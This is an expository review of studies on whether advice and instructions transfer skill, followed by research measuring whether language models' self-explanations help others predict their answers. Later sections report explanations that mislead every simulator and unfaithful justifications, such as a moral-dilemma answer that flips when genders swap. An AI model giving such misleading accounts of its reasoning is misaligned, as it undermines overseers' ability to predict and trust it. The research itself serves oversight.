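If people can write good instructions without much skill, the most skilled people may not write the best ones. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested this in a series of studies with 8,693 adults. Most participants played Word Scramble, in which they had 60 seconds to find words in a grid of 16 letters. Each word needed at least three letters and had to follow a path of touching squares without using any square twice (Young, 2022, *Top performers don’t always provide the best advice*).

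The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes a study in which more than 1,100 people played three rounds of a game and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred the best performers. To check whether this preference was sensible, the researchers had 100 advisors play six rounds, write advice for future players and rate how good it was. Another 2,085 people played one round, some then read the advice of a randomly chosen advisor, and everyone played five more.

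This is much like the yoked-partner method, but on a larger scale. If half of the 2,085 received advice, each advisor had about ten readers instead of one partner. The readers also played before they saw the advice, so the researchers had a starting score for each reader.

People did better after they read the advice, but players of this game also improve with practice, so we can't tell from this alone how much the advice helped. Comparing advisors is more informative because all the readers had the same amount of practice. On average, advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the others. The pattern was similar with darts.

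The result may reflect the game as much as the advisors. Someone with a large vocabulary will find more words, but she cannot pass that vocabulary on in a few lines of advice. If the best players were ahead mainly because of what they knew before they started, they may have had no better methods to teach. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the learners acquired everything they knew about the strings during the study. Researchers could test this explanation by training people in a game where prior knowledge hardly matters and seeing whether those who learned most gave the best advice.

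Levari and colleagues offer other explanations. A very good player may not think to mention what comes naturally to her, or may explain it badly. She may also give more advice than a reader can use.

### Why the best players' advice seemed better

Advice from top performers didn't help readers more than advice from other players, at least over the next few rounds. Readers thought it had, although the researchers had told them nothing about how well their advisors had played. The top performers also believed they had given the best advice.

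To find out why, two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the advice on seven features, such as how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers thought the advice was and how much they thought they had improved, but it did not predict how much the advice actually helped. Top performers made more suggestions, and readers apparently took this as a sign of quality.

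This is stronger evidence against ratings than the possibility that a well-phrased report might impress a judge, because these people had used the advice themselves. A player who improves from 12 words to 15 can't tell how many she would have found without the advice. If she remembers reading eight sensible suggestions, she may well credit them for the improvement. Researchers can estimate the advice's effect by comparing groups, but individual players don't see that comparison.

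Young notes that the longer advice might have worked better if people had had more time to absorb it. Five one-minute rounds gave them little chance to try eight suggestions one at a time. The studies also concerned advice on how to do something, so their results may not apply to advice on what to choose. A successful investor may be unable to teach anyone to invest, but her opinion on what to buy could still be valuable.

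Readers may also ignore advice. In *Overreliance on inefficient computer-mediated information retrieval is countermanded by strategy advice* (2023), people could answer questions from memory or look up the answers on a computer. The experimenters advised one group to try memory first. This group took an average of 1,909 milliseconds to respond, and the group without advice took 1,963, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.325). After the experimenters excluded 16 people who had not followed the advice, the advised group's average fell to 1,704 milliseconds, and the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.014).

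The second result may exaggerate the effect of following the advice, because the researchers excluded people who ignored it but could not exclude those in the no-advice group who would have ignored it. If the two groups began the same size, the 16 excluded people must have averaged about 2,330 milliseconds, far slower than people who received no advice. Continuing to use the computer may have slowed them down, or they may have kept using it because their memories were poor. The first result is the relevant one for deciding whether to give the advice, because some people who receive it will ignore it.

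### A different task can reverse the ranking

So far, each study has tested people on the task the instructions were about. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) asked whether experts find it hard to instruct novices because they organise their knowledge too abstractly. Either experts or beginners gave instructions for an electronic wiring task. Keil (2022) writes in *Expertise*, a blog post about the paper, that the instructors made videos for novices. The experts' videos contained more abstract and advanced statements, and the beginners' contained more simple, concrete ones.

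Novices who had learned from beginners did better on the circuit shown in the video than those who had learned from experts. Half of the novices then built the same circuit again, and the other half built a different one. Those who had learned from experts did better on the different circuit. Whether beginners or experts seemed to give better instructions therefore depended on which circuit was tested.

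A made-up example suggests why. "Put the red wire in the third clip" is easy to follow but useless when the next circuit has no red wire. "The current needs a complete path back to the battery" doesn't tell a novice where to put anything, but it applies to every circuit he will build. Rules that name particular letters have the same weakness as the red wire instruction when a partner's grammar uses different letters.

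The novices who had learned from experts also improved more when they repeated the first circuit. They didn't necessarily overtake the others, though, because they started behind. For example, if they went from 60 to 80 while the others went from 80 to 88 (invented scores), they would have improved more but would still be doing worse.

The reversal may have another cause. People who struggled with the first circuit may have had to work out more for themselves, which may have prepared them for the next one. The experts' abstract ideas would then explain less of the reversal. Giving some novices the new circuit immediately after the video, without the first circuit, would help to separate the two explanations.

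### When a theory narrows the search

General statements help with new problems only if they are right and reasonably complete. Researchers in Lille, France, studied what happens when people pass on their own theories. They asked 140 university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels.

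Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia. It also gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side, which requires moving the top and right-hand weights outwards. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

The students worked one after another in chains of five, and each had five attempts. In half of the 28 chains, students passed on only their last two wheels and the speeds those wheels had reached. In the other half, they also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters about what makes the wheel faster. A student's pay depended partly on how well the next person did, which gave students a reason to write something useful.

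Students who passed on only wheels made good progress without understanding much more. Average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, closing a little over 70 percent of the gap to the maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which of two wheels would be faster, for ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.60 correct and the fifth 4.47. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 3.3.

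Written theories made no clear difference to speed, and only the last students in the chains understood the wheel slightly better with them. Without theories, wheels gained about 5.4 metres an hour with each new student. Theories could plausibly have changed this gain by anywhere from −7.1 to +2.5 metres an hour, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or considerable harm.

It was also a demanding test of what words can add, because these students already had two good wheels to copy and could try out five of their own, whereas a yoked partner in the grammar experiment had only a transcript. A theory could improve their speed only if it added something they had not learned from the wheels and their own attempts.

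The theories had a much more noticeable effect on which wheels people tried. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, 6 received both, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students with the axle theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and students with the centre-of-mass theory built lopsided ones. Students without a theory tried a wider range.

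People with a theory also came away with a better understanding of the part of the problem it covered than students without a theory, but a worse understanding of the other part. Because the test had five questions on each part, the gain and the loss largely cancelled out in the total score. In a problem with ten relevant factors, a theory about one of them could leave people worse informed about the other nine.

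The theories may have had this effect by limiting what people tried. Among the students who inherited only wheels, those who built only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, and the reverse was true of those who built only lopsided wheels. These students had no theory to distract them, but they had never seen the evidence needed to understand the other factor.

The researchers had not planned these comparisons or assigned the theories at random. A student who believed in keeping the weights close to the axle probably left two compact wheels along with that advice, so the next person may have been copying the wheels as much as following the theory. Giving everyone the same two wheels and varying only the theory would show how much the theory alone narrowed the search.

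## How is a machine's explanation tested in the same way?

Machine-learning researchers usually ask the receiver of a model's explanation to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. They call this receiver a simulator, and it can be a person or another model.

Simulatability now means how well a simulator can predict a model, but it first had a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for a bank's scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment. But T5-Base, a language model that is small by today's standards, has 220 million parameters, and going through them once at one per second,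 day and night, would take about seven years.

Lipton added that no type of model passes automatically, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that a person could only step through a model that performs at human level or below. This is a fair objection to testing large models, which are the ones people most want explained, but it is slightly overstated. Anyone can work out the halfway rule for the sugar factory by hand, and it controls the factory much better than people do.

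This definition involves no explanation, because the person has the model itself. Lipton treated verbal explanations separately and noted that people give useful ones without showing how their brains work. Friedler, Roy and colleagues (2019) still used this stricter definition in a study with 1,000 participants, but they also tested whether people could predict a model's output after a small change to its input. Such predictions have since largely replaced stepping through the calculations.

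### Predicting before and after an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests that don't require anyone to follow the model's calculations. Suppose a model decides whether to approve loans. In forward simulation, a person sees an applicant's details and an explanation, and predicts whether the model will approve the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees that the model refused the loan, and works out what would have to change for the model to approve it.

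In later versions of the counterfactual test, researchers mostly change the applicant's details themselves and ask people what the model will now decide, rather than asking people to invent the changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this because it is easier to run on a large scale.

Hase and Bansal changed forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, because many explanations reveal that output. One method they tested, LIME, lists the features that seemed to matter most for a prediction and gives each a weight, but it also shows the predicted probability. They therefore showed people explanations for some inputs and tested them on others.

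Thirty-two students predicted the outputs of neural networks. Some networks classified sentences from film reviews by whether they were positive, and others classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version before and after reading an explanation.

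Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half the inputs in the forward test, so students could not score well just by predicting the right answer every time. In the counterfactual test, the network's answer changed on half of the altered inputs, so assuming it always stayed the same would not work either.

The students' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test with explanations that showed a similar training example (p = 0.032). The other three methods had no clear effect in any comparison. But the researchers reported 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 in that many. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that even the two best methods help.

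Part of the gain could also have come from practice. Everyone predicted the same inputs twice, and in the forward test they studied the same examples twice. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations, but no group repeated the test without them.

Newer studies mostly test explanations that language models write themselves, and they often use other language models as simulators. A model can make each prediction with no memory of having seen the question before, which removes the practice effect. But it may read an explanation differently from a person, so some researchers also test people.

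### When the explanation gives away the answer

Written explanations often contain the answer they are supposed to explain. In an example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a model had to choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. Its explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted."

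Anyone who reads this explanation will predict that the model chose exhaustion. But it gives no reason to prefer exhaustion to passing out, so the reader learns almost nothing about how the model chooses. This is leakage, where the simulator predicts correctly because the explanation reveals the answer.

An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. It is hard to explain why someone chose exhaustion without mentioning it. The researchers estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85 percent of the time for a set of common-sense questions like the marathon one, and 97 percent of the time for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The difficulty is measuring what else the simulator learns from the explanation.

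Hase and colleagues had a simulator predict each of the model's answers three times, using the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. If the simulator got the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanation improved on the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two gains:

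$$\text{LAS} = \frac{\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}$$

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives equal weight to explanations that leak, meaning they give the answer away, and those that don't. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, of which 80 leak (these numbers are invented). For those 80, the simulator predicts 56 answers correctly from the input alone and 76 when it also has the explanation, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it goes from 10 correct to 8, a loss of 10 points. Accuracy across all 100 rises by 18 points, from 66 to 84 percent, but the LAS is only (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 because the explanations that didn't leak lowered accuracy.

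The adjustment can make a large difference with real explanations too. On the task with pairs of sentences, a simulator given explanations from two systems predicted 93.7 and 93.9 percent of their answers correctly, but one system had a LAS of −15.8 and the other 0.6. The low score came from non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator.

The method gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so if 97 percent of explanations leak, the remaining 3 percent determine half the score. Explanations that clearly point to the wrong answer also count as non-leaking. For example, someone who explained the choice "economic boom" wrote only "being able to use", which was one of the other options. The non-leaking group therefore mixes explanations that reveal no answer with ones that reveal the wrong answer, which probably makes some scores worse.

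The result also depends on the simulator. Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, which they trained to predict the models' answers while hiding the input or the explanation at random. People's explanations of the sentence pairs had a LAS of 4.3 with T5-Base and −1.1 with another language model, RoBERTa-Large. When three of the researchers played the simulator, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5-Base had classed as non-leaking. A less capable simulator misses some leaks, so its score counts some leaking explanations in the non-leaking group.

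### Asking about new inputs

Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by asking the simulator about an input that the explanation was not written for. Suppose the next question is what cyclists who ride too far in the heat might suffer from, with the options cramp, sunburn and dehydration. Knowing that the model chose exhaustion for the marathon runners hardly helps the simulator predict the model's new answer. The simulator normally sees the model's original answer even when it has no explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that answer adds nothing. Some risk remains, because an explanation may happen to mention the case that the simulator is asked about next.

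The term for this is counterfactual simulatability, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked out a formal version for explanations in ordinary language. A model receives an input $x$ and produces an answer and an explanation $e$. Someone who reads all three forms an idea of how the model will answer other inputs. For a new input $x'$, they write the answer that the reader infers as

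$$h_e(x') \in \{\text{the possible answers}\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

where ⊥ means "cannot tell". Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions among the new inputs for which the reader could infer an answer. If $C^*$ is the set of those inputs and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer to $x'$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } C^* \text{ where } h_e(x') = o_{x'}}{\text{number of inputs in } C^*}$$

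In one of their examples, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. We can try this explanation on five new questions, using made-up answers for the model.

| New question | What a reader infers | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes | match |
| Can parrots fly? | yes | yes | match |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | yes | match |
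| Can penguins fly? | yes | no | mismatch |
| Can bats fly? | cannot tell | yes | not counted |

The reader could infer four of the model's answers from the explanation and got three right, so precision is 3/4. The model's wrong answer about ostriches counts as a match because the explanation led the reader to expect it. The question about bats doesn't count because bats aren't birds, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

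When Dienes and colleagues scored learners' rules mechanically, they gave half credit for any string that no rule covered, which pulled the score of a very narrow report towards chance. Precision has no such penalty, so an explanation that applies to only one new question can score a perfect 1. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by making people predict every answer, whether or not the explanation seemed to apply.

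Chen and colleagues instead added a separate measure, simulation generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs in $C^*$. They tried three measures of similarity. The simplest divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word ("fly") out of three ("sparrows", "penguins" and "fly"), so their similarity is 1/3. Every other pair among the four questions that count also has a similarity of 1/3, so the generality is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

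Generality measured this way depends partly on wording. "Could a robin reach a rooftop without help?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share no important words, although the explanation helps with both for the same reason. Another of the three measures uses a language model to compare the questions' meanings, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

Readers can also disagree about what to infer from an explanation. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could use this to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because they expected it to compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, and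 to fill in missing facts from their own common sense.

Under this rule, the reader in the example about birds uses her own knowledge that penguins are birds. If the model had learned that penguins are not birds, its "no" would be consistent with its explanation but would still count against it. Chen and colleagues accepted this drawback because checking what a model has learned about every new question would take too long.

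Language models read each explanation and then wrote new questions for it, ten per explanation in the set of yes-or-no questions. Annotators could still infer an answer to only a little over half of them, so the "cannot tell" option greatly affects which questions count.

### How well could the simulator predict without the explanation?

Precision doesn't measure how much better someone predicts with the explanation than without it. Someone who had never read the explanation about birds might assume that the model knows the facts, and predict "yes" for sparrows and parrots and "no" for ostriches and penguins. She would be wrong only about ostriches, so she would also get three of the four right. In this example, the explanation had a precision of 0.75 but no benefit, because it replaced one wrong prediction with another.

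Several studies from 2026 deal with this by having the simulator predict the answer twice. In the first phase, it sees the original question, the model's answer to it and a new question. In the second phase, it sees all of this and the model's explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

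where $P$ is the simulator, $x$ and $y$ are the original question and answer, and $x'$ is the new question. They compare each prediction with the model's actual answer to $x'$ and subtract the first phase's score from the second's. The answers don't have to be "yes" or "no". In this study, models answered questions about a passage of text, and the researchers scored a prediction by whether it matched the model's answer exactly and by how many words the two had in common.

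People can take the same test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) described the model to participants as a "robot" and told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. Participants also rated their confidence and wrote down how they made their prediction. These notes can show when a participant ignored the explanation and answered from general knowledge.

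A simulator may also just repeat the model's original answer, which Hong and Roth call anchoring. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question and to 70 of 100 new ones. A simulator that always copies the original answer predicts 70 of the new answers correctly. An explanation can raise this score only by showing which new questions will change the model's answer. If researchers chose new questions that almost never changed the answer, even an excellent explanation could do little to raise the score.

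The choice of simulator also matters. On one type of question, a weaker language model predicted 40.5 percent of answers correctly without explanations, and a stronger one predicted 62.7 percent. The stronger model had less room to improve, so the same explanations may seem less useful when tested with a more capable simulator.

### What share of the errors does an explanation remove?

To allow for this difference in room to improve, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

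$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a simulator predicts 70 percent of a model's answers without explanations and 80 percent with them, the NSG is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.10}{0.30} \approx 0.33$$

The explanations reduced the simulator's errors from 30 to 20 per hundred predictions, a drop of one third. A weaker simulator whose accuracy rose from 40 to 60 percent would have the same NSG, because its errors would also fall by a third, from 60 to 40. If accuracy fell from 70 to 64 percent, the NSG would be −0.2, meaning the explanations misled the simulator more often than they helped it.

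Equal NSG values don't necessarily mean the explanations were equally informative. The 30 answers that the better simulator got wrong may have been much harder to predict than most of the 60 that the weaker one got wrong. The measure also becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If a simulator gets 95 out of 100 right without explanations, one more correct prediction raises the NSG by 0.2. If it gets 70 right, one more raises the NSG by only about 0.03.

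Mayne and colleagues chose the new inputs carefully. Most of their cases came from existing datasets that describe people, such as heart patients or employees, and the models had to predict something about each person, such as whether a patient had heart disease. For each case, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For example, a model might predict that a patient in his forties has no heart disease, and the simulator would then have to predict the model's answer for an otherwise identical patient in his sixties. If the model's explanation gave age as a reason, the simulator would have reason to predict a different answer.

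Using cases already in a dataset avoids the medically implausible combinations that can arise when researchers or language models edit a case. Choosing similar cases also means that the simulator needs few facts that the explanation left out. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator would also need the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction would be little evidence about the quality of the explanation.

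NSG has the same form as the recovered share. The simulator's accuracy with the explanation corresponds to the score with the report, its accuracy without the explanation corresponds to the no-report baseline, and perfect prediction is the ceiling. A simulator can reach that ceiling only if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, which language models, like people, don't always do.

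To estimate how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times. They calculated the NSG that a simulator would have if it always predicted the model's most common answer to each question. This was 0.778 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for gemma-3-27B-it, compared with measured values of 0.356 and 0.349.

We can use the imaginary simulator as the ceiling instead. If $a$ is the accuracy with explanations, $b$ the accuracy without them and $c$ the imaginary simulator's accuracy, dividing the measured NSG by the highest reachable one gives

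$$\frac{(a-b)/(1-b)}{(c-b)/(1-b)} = \frac{a-b}{c-b}$$

which is a recovered share with $c$ as the ceiling. It is about 0.46 for Qwen3-32B and 0.38 for gemma-3-27B-it. The two models' explanations looked almost equally useful when the ceiling was perfect prediction, but Qwen3-32B's recovered more of what a simulator could possibly have predicted.

The baseline differs slightly from the one in the grammar experiment, where control participants had no information from any learner. A simulator without an explanation still has one of the model's answers, so NSG measures what the explanation adds to that answer. The table compares the other parts of the two designs, using the grammar experiment as the example of a yoked design.

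| Part of the test | Yoked-partner experiment | Simulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A learner who has practised the grammar | The model that gave the answer |
| Report | A transcript of spoken instructions | The model's explanation of one answer |
| Receiver | A partner who has not learned the grammar | A simulator, either a person or another model |
| Test items | Sets of letter strings | New inputs, often similar to the explained one |
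| Correct response | The valid string | Whatever the model answers, right or wrong |
| No-report baseline | Controls without a transcript | Predictions without the explanation |
| Ceiling | The learners' own score | Perfect prediction of the model |
| Measure | Recovered share | Normalised simulatability gain |

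## Do language models' explanations help others predict them?

In an early test with discouraging results, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people read explanations by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and predict the models' answers to new questions. The models answered yes-or-no questions that take several facts to work out, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The readers were online workers who had passed a short exam on the task. Precision, the share of their predictions that matched the model's answers, was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Random guessing would give about 50 percent.

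In one case, GPT-4 answered yes when asked if it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. Its explanation was that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked if pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

Readers might have predicted the models' answers nearly as well without the explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The two models got 76 percent of the original questions right on average, so if the new questions were about as hard, someone who always gave the correct answer would have matched the models about 76 percent of the time.

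On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, precision was 85 to 93 percent. But the simulator for that task was GPT-4, which may have predicted well partly because it would have chosen the same replies as the models it was predicting.

People's ratings of an explanation were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.012) when Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of every question. The raters judged how factually correct and logical each explanation was. Disagreement among them can't explain the result, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. The players who rated Word Scramble advice had the same trouble telling what had helped them. Precision does fall for very bad explanations, though. It dropped from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected.

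### Gains on short questions

Studies from 2026 added the missing baseline, prediction without explanations, and found that explanations do help on short questions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, four of them also among the 18, served as simulators, predicting the tested models' answers. The test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the datasets, every model's explanations made its answers easier to predict. The smallest gain in accuracy was 3.8 percentage points, for Qwen 3 0.6B. The largest was 10.8 points, for Gemma 3 4B, from 70.4 percent without explanations to 81.2 percent with them. The explanations removed 11.0 percent of the simulators' errors for Qwen and 36.5 percent for Gemma, a measure called normalised gain.

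Hong and Roth found apparently much larger gains on yes-or-no questions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B on the same questions Chen and colleagues had used. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. However, the simulators could decline to guess, and these refusals probably counted as errors, since without explanations the weaker simulator scored as low as 40.5 percent, which is below chance, on one type of question. Part of the gain may therefore have come from simulators guessing more often.

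Hong and Roth also tested people, using 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and seven follow-ups to each. The explanations improved people's predictions too, and participants' notes suggest that they used what they had read. This is reassuring because most other recent evidence comes from language-model simulators, which may use explanations differently from people.

Mayne and colleagues' simulators often predicted that the model would answer differently for two nearly identical patients when it had given the same answer for both, perhaps because they treated the one difference between them as important. Explanations helped correct this mistake. The table gives each simulator's accuracy and how often it made the mistake. All figures are percentages, and the errors removed are calculated from the two accuracies.

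| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Errors removed | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

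Fewer false changes could account for most or all of the gain. For gpt-oss-20b, the explanations cut false changes by 17.2 points and raised overall accuracy by 10.9. If $p$ is the share of pairs on which the model kept its answer, and $g$ is the gain in accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

$$10.9 = 17.2\,p + g\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is about 0.63, $g$ is zero, so the explanations did not help the simulator predict real changes. If $p$ is higher, they made it worse at predicting them. Models may well have kept their answers that often, because the two cases in most pairs differed in only one or two features. Learning that a difference doesn't matter to a model is still useful, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know when the model will change its answer.

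The two strongest simulators gained the least from the explanations, even when the gain is measured as a share of their errors. This comparison may not be exact, because they made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, but Hong and Roth's stronger simulator also gained less than their weaker one.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Very small models explained themselves worst, but among larger models, size made little consistent difference. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every increase in size, from 11 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 36 percent at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better than those with 12 and 27 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28 percent, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 34 percent. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer before answering also made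 little or no difference.

Model size mattered more in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), a related test that had models edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with rationales led to smaller edits that looked more like ones people would make, but these edits changed the models' decisions less often. As with Chen and colleagues' ratings, how convincing an explanation looked was a poor guide to what the model would do.

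### When everyone is misled

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them mislead every simulator. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after seeing it. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

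These rates are far too high to be coincidence. If each simulator were wrong on 20 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together on only about 3 cases in 10,000. But the explanations may not have caused all of the shared mistakes. The count includes cases where the simulators would have made the same mistake without an explanation, and cases where the model's answer was erratic. A better estimate of the harm would count only the cases where most simulators were right until they read the explanation.

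One of GPT-5.2's explanations seems to have been misleading. The model had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

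Moral dilemmas of this kind had the lowest average normalised gain of the seven datasets, at 6 percent, while diabetes prediction had the highest, at 43 percent. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30 percent, which means its explanations increased the simulators' errors by 30 percent. Averaged over all seven datasets, however, its explanations helped.

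Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models explaining their predictions of people's incomes were especially misleading about race or sex, the features whose influence they might be expected to hide. Highly misleading explanations were about as common when the two people differed in race, sex or age as when they did not, but about 60 percent more common when they differed in education. In the breast cancer data, the worst feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Education and radiation therapy may simply have been hard for the models to explain.

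Low stated confidence gives some warning that a model's explanation will be less helpful. Explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points when models said they were highly confident in an answer, compared with 10.2 at medium confidence and 4.5 at low. Highly confident answers were no more likely to be correct, however. Models also chose "low" for only about 2 percent of predictions, so this warning would rarely appear.

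### Which kind of explanation helps most?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards. A program can also work out which parts of the input most affected the answer, which is called feature attribution. Hong and Roth studied questions about a passage and put the attributions into words so that they could compare all three kinds of explanation.

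They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5-mini was the simulator. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
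| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template helped the simulator far more than having another model turn the same kind of evidence into smoother prose. Pointing out the sentence's key words reduced the benefit. The simulator had the whole passage in every condition, so the quotation added only information about what the model had used.

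The large gain from reasoning calls for some caution, because the reasoning can leak information about the model's answer to the new question. In one of the researchers' examples, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning about the original question, the model had noted that the passage never mentions this office, only an Office of Western Medicine. Given that remark, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Such leakage may be common when both questions come from one short passage and the model writes several sentences about it.

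Other studies did not find that reasoning was better. Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference in precision between reasoning and later justifications. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, justifications did very slightly better with both simulators. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' finished explanations helped simulators more than their reasoning did. The reasoning was about five times as long (722 words against 135), so the useful parts may have been hard to find. It therefore seems unwise to assume that a model's reasoning is the better guide to its behaviour because it came first.

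### No gain on surprising behaviour

All of these studies used questions with short answers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of longer and messier behaviour. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected in the responses. Claude then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the unexpected behaviour.

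In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently treated the inputs as a minimum and a maximum because of their original names.

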